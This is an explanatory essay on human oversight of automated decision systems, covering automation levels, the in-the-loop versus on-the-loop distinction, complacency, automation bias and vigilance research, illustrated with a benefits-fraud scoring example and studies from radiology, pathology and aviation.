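# Human oversight of automated decisions and the risk of handing over judgement too early

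## What does it mean to hand a decision to a machine too early?

Human oversight of automated decisions means assigning a person to watch, approve or correct a system whose output would otherwise be final. Pilots oversee autopilots, radiologists read scans alongside detection software, and welfare staff review claims that a statistical model has scored for fraud. Engineers and psychologists have studied this since at least the 1970s, at first in aircraft, industrial plants and remote-controlled vehicles. Lawyers and computer scientists joined them once software began to sort loan applicants, job candidates and benefit claimants. A recurring worry in this work is premature delegation, which means letting a machine's output settle decisions before the machine is good enough, before anyone has evidence that it is, or before people can notice and undo its errors.

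An official who signs whatever the computer produces has delegated the decision to it, even without a formal transfer of authority.

### How advice turns into a decision

Imagine a benefits officer who reviews requests for advance payments. One spring the department adds a fraud score to each request. At first the officer reads the whole file and treats the score as one more fact. High scores do tend to go with odd-looking files, so after a few hundred cases the officer expects trouble in high-scoring files and skims the low-scoring ones. The caseload grows because the score is supposed to save time, and anyone who departs from the score has to justify it in writing. By the second year the officer almost never departs from it. A manager then notices that the reviews change almost nothing and asks why the department pays for them. That month the department starts paying low-scoring requests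 and suspending high-scoring ones without review.

In practice, the officer had handed over most of the decisions a year before the manager's order, without anyone choosing that, even though the order looks like the moment of delegation.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), describes a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decisions, but they frequently followed the score. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for such cases and advises organisations to treat a system as automatic if staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

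Staff may defer to a program even when they think it is poor, as many advisers in Polish job centres did. From 2014 to 2019, the centres used a profiling program that placed each unemployed person in one of three categories, which determined the help they were offered. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, adds that the rules made a change difficult. In the government's own evaluation, reported in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed.

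Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) offers a contrast. Since about 2022, according to the legal magazine Counsel, a model has scored new requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and flagged those above a threshold for staff to review. "Real people always make the final call," a spokesperson told Civil Service World, in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* Departments often make this claim, and here some evidence supports it. Foxglove, a campaigning legal group that spent three years preparing a challenge to the department's fraud algorithm, reports in *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* that caseworkers receive a random mix of high-risk and low-risk cases and never see the score, so they cannot rely on it when they decide.

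Even so, the score determines who waits for their money while an officer decides whether the claim is honest. A diagram in The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) shows the department pausing payment on high-scoring claims during this review.

### Levels and stages of automation

Researchers still describe such mixtures with a scale from underwater engineering. It comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how people control vehicles and mechanical arms from a distance. Sheridan's laboratory at MIT was then programming an arm to take a nut off a bolt and put it in a box. The operator could start the routine with a button and take back control by pulling on the stick. Sheridan and Verplank distinguished ten levels, from full manual control to full automation. The table paraphrases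 the version in common use and applies it to the imaginary benefits office.

| Level | What the computer does | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The officer reads the file unaided |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The screen shows every possible ruling |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows "pay" and "investigate" |
| 4 | Recommends one | The screen shows "investigate" |
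| 5 | Carries out the recommendation if the person approves | The officer clicks to confirm a suspension |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it in time | The suspension starts at five o'clock unless the officer stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | The officer receives a notice of each suspension |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | The officer can look up suspensions |
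| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only when the program so determines | The officer receives notice of some suspensions |
| 10 | Acts with no human part | No officer handles the claim |

A single number for how automated a whole job is hides differences between its parts, so in 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A designer can set a different level of automation for each stage. In the British system, software does most of the analysis and staff choose the outcome, but the pause in payment belongs to the fourth stage and comes before any officer has made a choice.

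These schemes have been less successful at predicting how people will behave. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the researcher David Kaber, agree with him that models of this kind may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and they find the gap between prediction and observation frustrating. A level specifies which tasks are assigned to the person, but not whether the person performs them.

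### In the loop and on the loop

Policy documents mostly use coarser terms. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, while a person "on the loop" watches and steps in when needed. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) adds a third arrangement, "out of the loop", for tasks such as collision detection, where people may react too slowly to help.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a cleaner test, based on what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision is made, the person is in the loop and works as a "gate". If the decision goes ahead anyway, the person is on the loop and works as a "switch". On the ten-level scale, the dividing line falls between level 5, where the computer waits for approval, and level 6, where it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the decision. Although this is only one step on the scale, it reverses the effect of an inattentive overseer,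 from holding decisions up to letting them through.

The test awkwardly counts an officer as in the loop whenever the system requires their signature, however routine signing has become, and Baum and Laux accept this. Being in the loop only describes the officer's place in the process, while real oversight also takes information, ability and authority. Baum and Laux also ask whether the person forms a judgement independently of the machine or through it. An officer who sees a score of 92 before reading the file may find things in it suspicious that a colleague without the score would pass over.

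A person on the loop can intervene while the system runs, review its records every week, or set limits before it starts. Baum and Laux describe a car whose driver is in the loop for one task and on the loop for others. The driver must confirm a lane change and can override the car's choice of route, but has no time to correct emergency braking and can at most adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

The phrase "human in the loop" is confusing partly because of its history. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to three fields. In aviation the human prevents harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons the human authorises an attack, and in machine learning the human supplies feedback for training. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) accepts the metaphor for robotic control and for systems that learn from human feedback, but would drop it for deployed systems that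 make or advise on decisions. Sheridan's undersea systems had an actual loop, in which information came up from sensors and commands went back down to motors, but a benefits decision has no such return path. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means keeping them informed, so the phrase can describe both someone who controls a system and someone who is only told what it does. Wilson and colleagues are right that vendors profit from this ambiguity, but the distinction between a gate and a switch doesn't depend on the metaphor and is worth keeping.

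Nearly everyone interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described a human in the loop as the present default, and many expected humans to shift to watching from outside. One participant, speaking of the energy industry, hoped to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. Much depends on whether that confidence comes from tests or only from a year without incidents.

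### Misuse, disuse, abuse and the errors that follow

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley distinguish four ways people relate to automation. Use means an operator voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse means relying on it too much, and disuse means neglecting it when it would help. Abuse means designers or managers automating a function without due regard for the people who have to run it, which leaves the operator with whatever the machine doesn't do. One example is a railway whose managers allowed drivers no manual control of their trains, even in bad weather. The category of abuse is useful because it shifts blame from operators to designers and managers. In the benefits office, the manager who raised the caseload is at least as responsible as the officer who stopped reading.

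Later researchers gave narrower names to the mistakes people make with automation. Automation complacency means checking a machine less than its error rate and the stakes warrant, usually because it has worked well so far. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. The crew made an omission error, which means missing a problem because the machine did not flag it.

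Automation bias is giving a machine's output more weight than the other available evidence justifies. Thom Hawkins, writing for the Modern War Institute, describes a cashier who told Hawkins's mother that an ordinary paperback cost over a thousand dollars and pointed at the monitor when she objected. Acting on a machine's wrong advice is called a commission error. The EDPS cites an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms less accurately when the software suggested a wrong classification.

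Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have been right. Lee and See describe paper-mill operators who refused to use automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Aversion often has a reasonable cause. Parasuraman and Riley trace much of people's failure to use automation to false alarms, which become more common when designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is.

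### Three senses of "too early"

The clearest case of handing over a decision too early is when the machine is not good enough. How good it must be depends on the step it takes over. The DWP told Civil Service World that its model was "three times better at identifying fraud risk". Suppose this means that a flagged claim is three times as likely to be fraudulent as one picked at random, and suppose that 3 in every 100 claims are fraudulent. Then 9 of every 100 flagged claims are fraudulent and 91 are honest. The model would help staff choose which files to open first, but if it decided which claims to refuse, most of the refusals would be wrong.

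Delegation is also premature when nobody has the evidence to justify it, even if the machine later proves excellent. The imaginary manager took the officers' near-constant agreement with the score as evidence, but officers who approve everything will agree with the score whether or not the machine works. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in tests for job candidates, who can paste the task into an AI assistant and send back the reply. It proposes first measuring the "AI floor", which is how often a candidate could pass using the most successful low-effort strategy, whether that is plain copying or something slightly cleverer. Examiners need this baseline to tell a skilled user from a copier, and an office needs a similar one to know what its reviewers contribute.

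Finally, it is too early to hand over a decision when people cannot notice and undo the machine's errors. In the Guardian's diagram, the outcome of each review goes back into the model. If reviewers just repeated the score, the model would be training on its own past output. If they opened only high-scoring files, they would never find a fraudulent claim with a low score. The random mix that Foxglove describes guards against this because it includes some low-scoring claims. Undoing an error can be harder than finding it, because a department can release an advance it wrongly withheld but cannot undo the weeks a family spent without the money.

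These conditions affect one another. For example, a mediocre spam filter is good enough for most people, largely because they can look in the spam folder.

### Handing over too late

The opposite mistake is to keep a person in charge after they have begun to make decisions worse. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) noted in *A Framework of Automation Use* that research had found that human operators often under-use automated aids and often rely on them too much.

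An overseer can slide from helpful to harmful without changing at all. Two quantities decide the matter: the catch rate, which is the share of the machine's errors that the overseer corrects, and the false override rate, which is the share of its correct outputs that the overseer changes to wrong ones. Take an invented case of 1,000 claims, of which the machine gets 100 wrong. An officer with a catch rate of 50% and a false override rate of 2% repairs 50 errors and introduces 18, so that 68 remain. Now let the machine improve until it gets only 20 wrong. The same officer repairs 10 and introduces about 20, and the office ends with 30 errors where the machine alone would have made 20. In general, review reduces errors only while

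*machine's error rate × catch rate > (1 − machine's error rate) × false override rate.*

This counts all errors as equally serious, which they seldom are. An officer who catches the few disastrous errors may be worth having even if they make a larger number of trivial ones.

Handing over a decision too late also does harm. If cars waited for the driver's consent before emergency braking, people would die whom automatic braking would have saved. In offices, the harm is mostly wasted money and longer waits. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) records that 20% of the claims the DWP examined under one large review programme in 2024–25 were incorrect, against an expected 24%, so four reviews in five found no error. Better automatic selection could spare some of those claimants the check and free staff for other cases. A department that refused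 it out of caution would give up those possible gains.

### What the overseer is for

Whether a handover comes too early also depends on why a person was involved in the decision. The usual reason is accuracy. The EDPS calls oversight effective when it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", and researchers can test for that by comparing decisions made with and without the reviewer.

A second reason is that someone should be able to explain the decision and answer for it. One participant in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* works on defence surveillance under a national law that requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, however capable the technology becomes. But accountability can become a sham. Wilson and colleagues quote the researcher Ben Green's warning that oversight policies let agencies "shirk accountability" for flawed algorithms. A reviewer who has four minutes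 per file and no real power to say no can be blamed for a decision but can hardly account for it.

The remaining reason is the dignity of the person affected. The debate on autonomous weapons treats dignity as a separate problem from compliance and responsibility, and Wilson and colleagues adopt that division and see it in health care and finance too. On this view, people are owed a hearing from someone who can understand their circumstances, even if a program would reach the same result. An experiment showing that reviewers add mistakes would count heavily against using them as checkers but would barely weaken the case for a hearing, provided the reviewer actually reads what the claimant wrote.

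## Why do people stop checking a machine that usually works?

Before there was much automation to check, psychologists were already asking why people stop paying attention to a screen. During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar displays for blips that indicated German submarines. They had extensive training and obvious reasons to do the job well, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

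### Watching for something that seldom happens

Mackworth asked people to watch a clock-like dial whose pointer moved in steps and to report the occasional double step. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Psychologists call this drop the vigilance decrement and have found it in many kinds of task. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research on it, notes that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed it in Mackworth's experiments. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

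Researchers still disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory, the usual framework, separates sensitivity (how well an observer can tell a signal from the background) from criterion (how much evidence they want before reporting one). A radar operator two hours into a patrol may see faint blips less well, or may see them as well as before but want a stronger one before reporting it. In two 1963 papers, Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found lower sensitivity. The operator may also have stopped looking for a while. That reduces both correct reports and false alarms, so it is hard to distinguish in the data from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

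An officer who must sign every file has one advantage over a lookout, because the file stays on the screen until the officer decides. But people miss rare things even then. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

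Expertise offers limited protection against missing rare problems. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 test mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. Only about 1% of all the mammograms in that period showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the test set. Six of the fourteen radiologists later read all 100 test cases in one session, so half the cases they saw showed cancer, and they missed 12%. The comparison is imperfect because the first reading took place in a clinic and the second in a laboratory, where the radiologists knew they were in a study. But Evans and colleagues point out that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real. In the laboratory, all six readers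 found seven of the fifteen cancers missed in the clinic.

Rarity seems mainly to change people's criterion, which is how readily they report a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much readier to answer "absent", by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change reliably. The true shift is probably smaller, because larger studies tended to find smaller shifts. The shift was also bigger when people learned after each case whether they had been right, perhaps because nearly all of that feedback confirmed that there was no target. People who review a good machine's output get much the same feedback, because there is rarely an error to find.

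Some of this shift is good sense. To keep the total cost of mistakes down, an observer should report a target only when

*strength of evidence > (1 − p) / p × cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss.*

Here *p* is the share of cases that contain a target, and the strength of the evidence is how many times more likely that evidence would be with a target present than without one. The factor (1 − p) / p is 1 when half the cases contain a target and 999 when one case in 1,000 does. At 999, the observer should demand very strong evidence before reporting a target, unless a miss is far worse than a false alarm. A miss usually is far worse in cancer screening, so the habit of demanding strong evidence for rare targets, which serves people well in daily life, can be wrong for that job.

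Attention plays a part too. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, and after a quarter of the displays asked whether their minds had been on the task. People missed more Ts when their minds wandered, and on displays that contained a T, people who seldom saw one mind-wandered more. Once the analysis accounted for wandering, the rarity of Ts explained little more. Dewis and colleagues do not conclude that wandering explains everything, which is sensible because some of their models fitted the data almost equally well. People also gave more false alarms when their minds wandered, whereas a stricter criterion for reporting a target produces fewer, so people may miss rare targets in more than one way.

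### Adding a machine

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) studied people supervising a machine, which none of the experiments above did. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They were also supposed to notice the malfunctions that the routine missed. For some people, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high, across four 30-minute sessions. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

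After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. When people only had to monitor the automation, without also doing the tracking and fuel tasks, they detected failures very efficiently, and varying the reliability made no difference.

Time on watch can't explain the gap between the groups, because their sessions were equally long. Plausibly, people with a steady routine formed an opinion of it early, stopped revising that opinion, and spent the attention they saved on their manual tasks. In *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, Gawron (2019) notes that Singh and colleagues linked complacency to "premature cognitive commitment" while developing a questionnaire on it.

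Reports from real cockpits show the same pattern. Gawron describes an analysis of 143 aviation incidents from 1986 to 1992, in which failure to monitor was the main way crews lost track of their situation. The most common reason they failed to monitor was distraction by another task. This ranking may overstate distraction, because pilots may find it easier to report that they were busy than that they trusted the autopilot too much. But distraction also fits an earlier accident, in 1972, when the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami were so occupied with a faulty landing-gear light that they did not notice the aircraft descending into the Everglades.

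### How quiet experience leads to less checking

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and proposed one attention-based model for both. In this model, how much attention the machine's output gets depends on the person, the situation and the machine. This would explain how the benefits officer came to skim files. On a busy afternoon, nobody else will answer the telephone or write the letters, but the fraud score arrives whether or not anyone checks it, so the officer spends less time checking. The machine is right, so nothing bad happens, and the next day it feels safe to check a little less. This continues until there is a failure the officer can't help noticing.

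The officer's experience is a poor guide to when that will be. If the machine errs once in 1,000 cases, an officer who checks 300 files perfectly has a 74% chance of finding nothing wrong. If it errs twice as often, the chance is still 55%. An error that the officer misses also looks like a correct output. At the 1-in-1,000 rate, someone who caught only 27% of errors, as the players did with the rarest items in the screening game, would find one in about 3,700 cases and could honestly report that the machine errs about a quarter as often as it does.

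Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also conclude that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. People do differ in how well they monitor automation. In an experiment that Gawron summarises, students who scored high on the complacency questionnaire were worse at monitoring an automated system and more prone to boredom, but the sample of 40 is small for guiding the hiring of inspectors.

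In this model, complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one, but the evidence for this is mixed. Mackworth's observers and the people hunting for Ts had nothing else to do, yet both groups missed plenty. Failures in the 1993 simulation may have been too frequent or too easy to see for neglect to show up in half-hour sessions. Experimenters need enough failures to measure, so laboratory machines break down far more often than the equipment airlines use. Competing tasks seem to make neglect quicker and worse without being necessary for it. Giving the overseer nothing else to do removes a distraction but probably adds boredom.

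### The job left over for people

Ten years before the flight-simulator experiment, Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation* that engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, along with the job of watching the automation. Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge argued that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can no longer effectively monitor a display on which very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor it, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. A classic way to keep operators attentive was to make them log readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

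People can keep detecting signals during a long watch, though they miss more as time passes. *The vigilance decrement* reproduces results from three laboratories, where detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one and from around 70% to just over 50% in the others, over watches of up to two hours. An observer who catches half the signals is still useful. But those signals came about 30 times an hour, and an overseer may wait months for a real failure. The safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had this kind of job.

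Bainbridge also argued that an operator who monitors a computer's decisions has "an impossible task", even if they never get tired. A company installs the computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is deciding well. The computer works faster and takes more factors into account, so the operator can't follow its reasoning as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear what standard the operator should use to judge the results.

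A person can sometimes check a decision they could not have made, because recognising a wrong answer can be much easier than producing the right one. A benefits officer who cannot calculate the odds of fraud can still see that the program has mixed up two people with the same name. Checking is hardest when errors look like ordinary output. Some automatic controls also mask a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control. Bainbridge wanted such systems to "fail obviously".

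Careful checking can make performance worse. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. At one automated plant, managers had to be present during the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. Manual control kept those operators in practice, and Bainbridge warned that people who only monitor lose the skill to take over.

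### Could it be sensible to check less?

Calling people complacent implies that they should have checked more. The aviation reporting system's definition, which Gawron quotes, includes the phrase "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that experimenters had not shown the assumption to be unjustified. A person with several displays can't watch them all at once. Even someone who checks each display as often as they should, given how often it fails and how serious those failures are, will miss a failure that happens while they are looking elsewhere. To prove complacency, experimenters would have to compare how often people looked with how often they should have.

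This is a good objection, and it weakens the 1993 result without refuting it, because the study measured the failures people detected rather than where they looked. Some people in the constant condition had a routine that was steadily poor, so on Moray and Inagaki's view they had every reason to keep looking. A defender of that view could reply that the other group had a better reason, because people learn more from each look when reliability keeps changing.

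Some experiments by Victor Riley, which Gawron also reviews, are harder to explain this way. Students were no less likely to use an automatic aid after it had failed, and in a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using one the whole time it was failing. But only 35% of the students used the aid under normal conditions and 50% under a heavy workload, so blind trust doesn't describe the students well either.

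A simple calculation shows how far the objection goes. Suppose a check takes 30 seconds and the machine makes one error in 1,000 cases. Finding one error then takes 1,000 checks, or about 8.3 hours. If the machine improves to one error in 10,000, it takes about 83 hours. In general,

*time per error found = time per check / (machine's error rate × catch rate).*

The figures of 8.3 and 83 hours are for a reviewer who catches every error. The table also includes a reviewer who catches 27% of errors, the rate for the rarest items in the screening game, and uses an assumed cost of $40 an hour.

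| Machine's error rate | Reviewer's catch rate | Time per error found | Cost per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 8.3 hours | $330 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 27% | 31 hours | $1,200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 83 hours | $3,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 27% | 309 hours | $12,300 |

Checking every case is worthwhile when an undetected error does more harm than the amount in the last column. If a wrongly stopped payment does a family $2,000 of harm, the department should check every file at the higher error rate, even with the poor reviewer, but not at the lower rate, even with the perfect one. Now suppose the machine dispenses drugs and its errors kill. If a life is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use, 30-second checks by the poor reviewer would be worth their cost even if the machine made only one fatal error in 8 million cases. That assumes the reviewer would still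 catch 27% of errors that rare, which is hard to believe. The calculation also leaves out the correct outputs that a reviewer changes to wrong ones.

The weakest part of the case for checking less is its assumption that the error rate is known. That rate can change when the software is updated or new kinds of cases appear. Someone who has stopped checking altogether will keep relying on an old rate, even if stopping made sense at the time. It therefore makes sense to keep checking some cases, even when checking all of them would be a waste.

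The people who check decisions and the people harmed by errors may also disagree about whether checking is worth the time. Suppose the benefits officer handles 400 files a day. Checking each one for 30 seconds takes three hours and twenty minutes, and at one error in 1,000 a perfect reviewer would find two errors in a five-day week. The officer would work late and get a reputation for being slow in order to find those two errors. A claimant would want the officer to spend the 30 seconds, and on the figures above the claimant is right. People who approve the actions of AI agents face a similar trade-off. After many similar requests, they may start granting them without reading them, a tendency called approval fatigue. The department can bring the officer's interests closer to the claimant's by allowing time for checks when it sets the caseload. If it doesn't, claimants, who have no say in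 the caseload, will be harmed by the errors that officers miss when they skim.

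## How often do people follow a machine's wrong advice?

Published rates of following a machine's wrong advice range from about 4% to about 80%. Some of that variation reflects real differences between tasks and people, and some comes from how researchers measure the rates.

### Omission and commission errors in experiments

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave later researchers a way to measure omission and commission errors separately. Students flew a simulated aircraft, some with a computerised aid that monitored the instruments and some without. The aid was reliable but not perfect. Sometimes it failed to announce an event, and a student who missed the event made an omission error. At other times it recommended an action that the instruments contradicted, and a student who took that action made a commission error. Students with the aid made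 both kinds of error, and they did worse at monitoring than students without it. Missing information cannot explain this, because the instruments were always correct and in view.

Radiologists make omission errors too. In a July 2026 study in the journal *Radiology*, the median reader's sensitivity (the share of cancers found) fell from 71% to 39% when software wrongly indicated that a mammogram was clear, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that the radiologists also looked at these cases less. Nobody has established how much looking would have been enough, so the comparison that Moray and Inagaki wanted is still incomplete.

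The best-known figures on commission errors come from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Beside each scan they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product, though the researchers had made it up. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggested rating was right, readers at all three experience levels rated about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers rated 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced readers 24.8% and very experienced readers 45.5%, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*.

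These results come from an unusual situation, because the pretend product was wrong in 30% of the later cases and a hospital would soon notice a real one that erred so often. The radiologists also did not read the scans without a suggestion, so the figures compare good advice with bad advice. Good advice probably raised the 80% figure, so the drop probably overstates the harm from bad advice compared with no advice. That harm would still be large unless radiologists working alone get most of these ratings wrong.

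### Several rates from the same experiment

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) report that pathology experts switched from a right answer to an AI's wrong one in only 7% of their readings with AI (38 of 560). The 28 participants first estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue on their own. Two weeks later they did it again with an estimate from a working AI system on the screen. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum percentage of tumour cells that one method of DNA sequencing needs.

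When pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, they followed the AI to the wrong side of the cut-off in 38 readings, or 7% of the total. They moved to the AI's side only 67 times, so 57% of those moves were wrong. The AI still brought their estimates closer to the truth on average. Without time pressure, their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. Some of the 38 readings might have crossed the cut-off anyway, because pathologists' estimates of tumour cells vary widely. There is no way to tell how many, since nobody in the study read the images twice without the AI.

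In a military experiment, too, the error rate depends on which rounds are counted. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. In the easier rounds with AI advice, members of the public changed a right answer to a wrong one 9.0% of the time (143 of 1,592 rounds) and cadets 3.9% (20 of 516). These totals include the rounds in which the AI was right, when nobody could make this error. For rounds with wrong advice only, the researchers' statistical model gives 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

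An invented example from the benefits office illustrates the differences. An officer judges 1,000 claims as honest or fraudulent, then sees the machine's answer for each and may change their own. The machine is right about 800 claims and wrong about 200.

| | Right at first, kept the answer | Right at first, changed to wrong | Wrong at first, kept the answer | Wrong at first, changed to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
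| Machine right | 600 | 0 | 140 | 60 |
| Machine wrong | 80 | 40 | 80 | 0 |

A researcher could report any of these as the rate of automation bias:

| What the researcher counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Changes from right to wrong, out of all claims | 40 / 1,000 | 4% |
| Changes from right to wrong, out of claims with wrong advice | 40 / 200 | 20% |
| Changes from right to wrong, out of claims with wrong advice that the officer had judged correctly at first | 40 / 120 | 33% |
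| Changes from right to wrong, out of all changes | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Wrong final answers, out of claims with wrong advice | 120 / 200 | 60% |

The pathologists' 7% and the cadets' 3.9% are the same kind of figure as the 4% here. The radiologists' results, like the 60%, count only the cases with wrong advice, and in those cases the inexperienced readers were wrong about 80% of the time. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of doctors in training, also counts only those cases. Both the 4% a vendor might quote and the 60% a critic might quote could be accurate for this officer.

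A department deciding whether to keep the officer as a checker needs the 60% figure, because it means the officer corrected the other 40% of the machine's errors. But that figure is a poor measure of the harm the advice does, because in 80 of the 120 wrong final answers, the officer had been wrong before seeing the machine's verdict. The 33% is a better measure of that harm, since it covers only the claims in which the officer started with a right answer that bad advice could change.

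### What makes wrong advice harder to reject

Differences in how the studies counted errors cannot explain all of the gap between their results. The pathologists and the cadets gave an answer before they saw the advice, while the radiologists had the suggestion beside the scan from the start. People who have already answered can compare their answer with the advice, and they may also be reluctant to change it. Answering first probably lowers the rate of commission errors, but these experiments cannot show by how much, because reading a mammogram and recognising an aircraft differ in too many other ways.

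Some errors are also harder to check than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) paid 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Workers caught 82% of miscopied numbers, such as those with two digits swapped, about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of a table, and 31% of errors that could be spotted only by understanding the reporting rules. They also rejected correct figures that they didn't understand. One figure was correct for a technical reason, but only 21% of workers accepted it. Workers spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones (54 seconds against 55), so they do not seem to have hesitated over the errors.

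Half of the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. This extra step made them mark fewer figures, so they missed more errors, and Beck and colleagues present this as a warning about cognitive shortcuts. But these workers also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for those who could reject a figure with one click, and a fuller statistical analysis found no difference. The extra work seems to have made people more likely to accept figures, whether right or wrong. The benefits officer who must justify every departure from the score in writing is under the same pressure, and whether it does harm depends on how often the score is right.

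Beck and colleagues found that workers who thought well of AI and automation missed more errors, and that workers who were sceptical of AI were more accurate. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. But four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, which gave suspicious workers an advantage. Sceptics also rejected more correct figures, so they might have been less accurate than other workers if the machine had been right 99% of the time. The researchers measured attitudes for only 1,230 of the workers and could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their accuracy.

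Workers who saw three correct figures at the start then performed about as well as those who saw three wrong ones. Perhaps three cases were too few for them to form an opinion of the machine, whereas the radiologists saw ten correct ratings before the first wrong one. A 75 pence bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers also had no clear effect, though a larger one might.

Time pressure made the pathologists lean more on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues gave them ten seconds per image for half of the images, and described each final estimate as a weighted average:

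*final estimate = (1 − w) × expert's first estimate + w × AI's estimate.*

Here *w* is the weight on the AI, from 0 if the expert ignores it to 1 if the expert adopts its number. Fitting a similar equation to the data gave a weight of 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. In both conditions, experts made 19 harmful changes in 280 readings. Their estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With only 19 cases in each condition, that difference could be due to chance.

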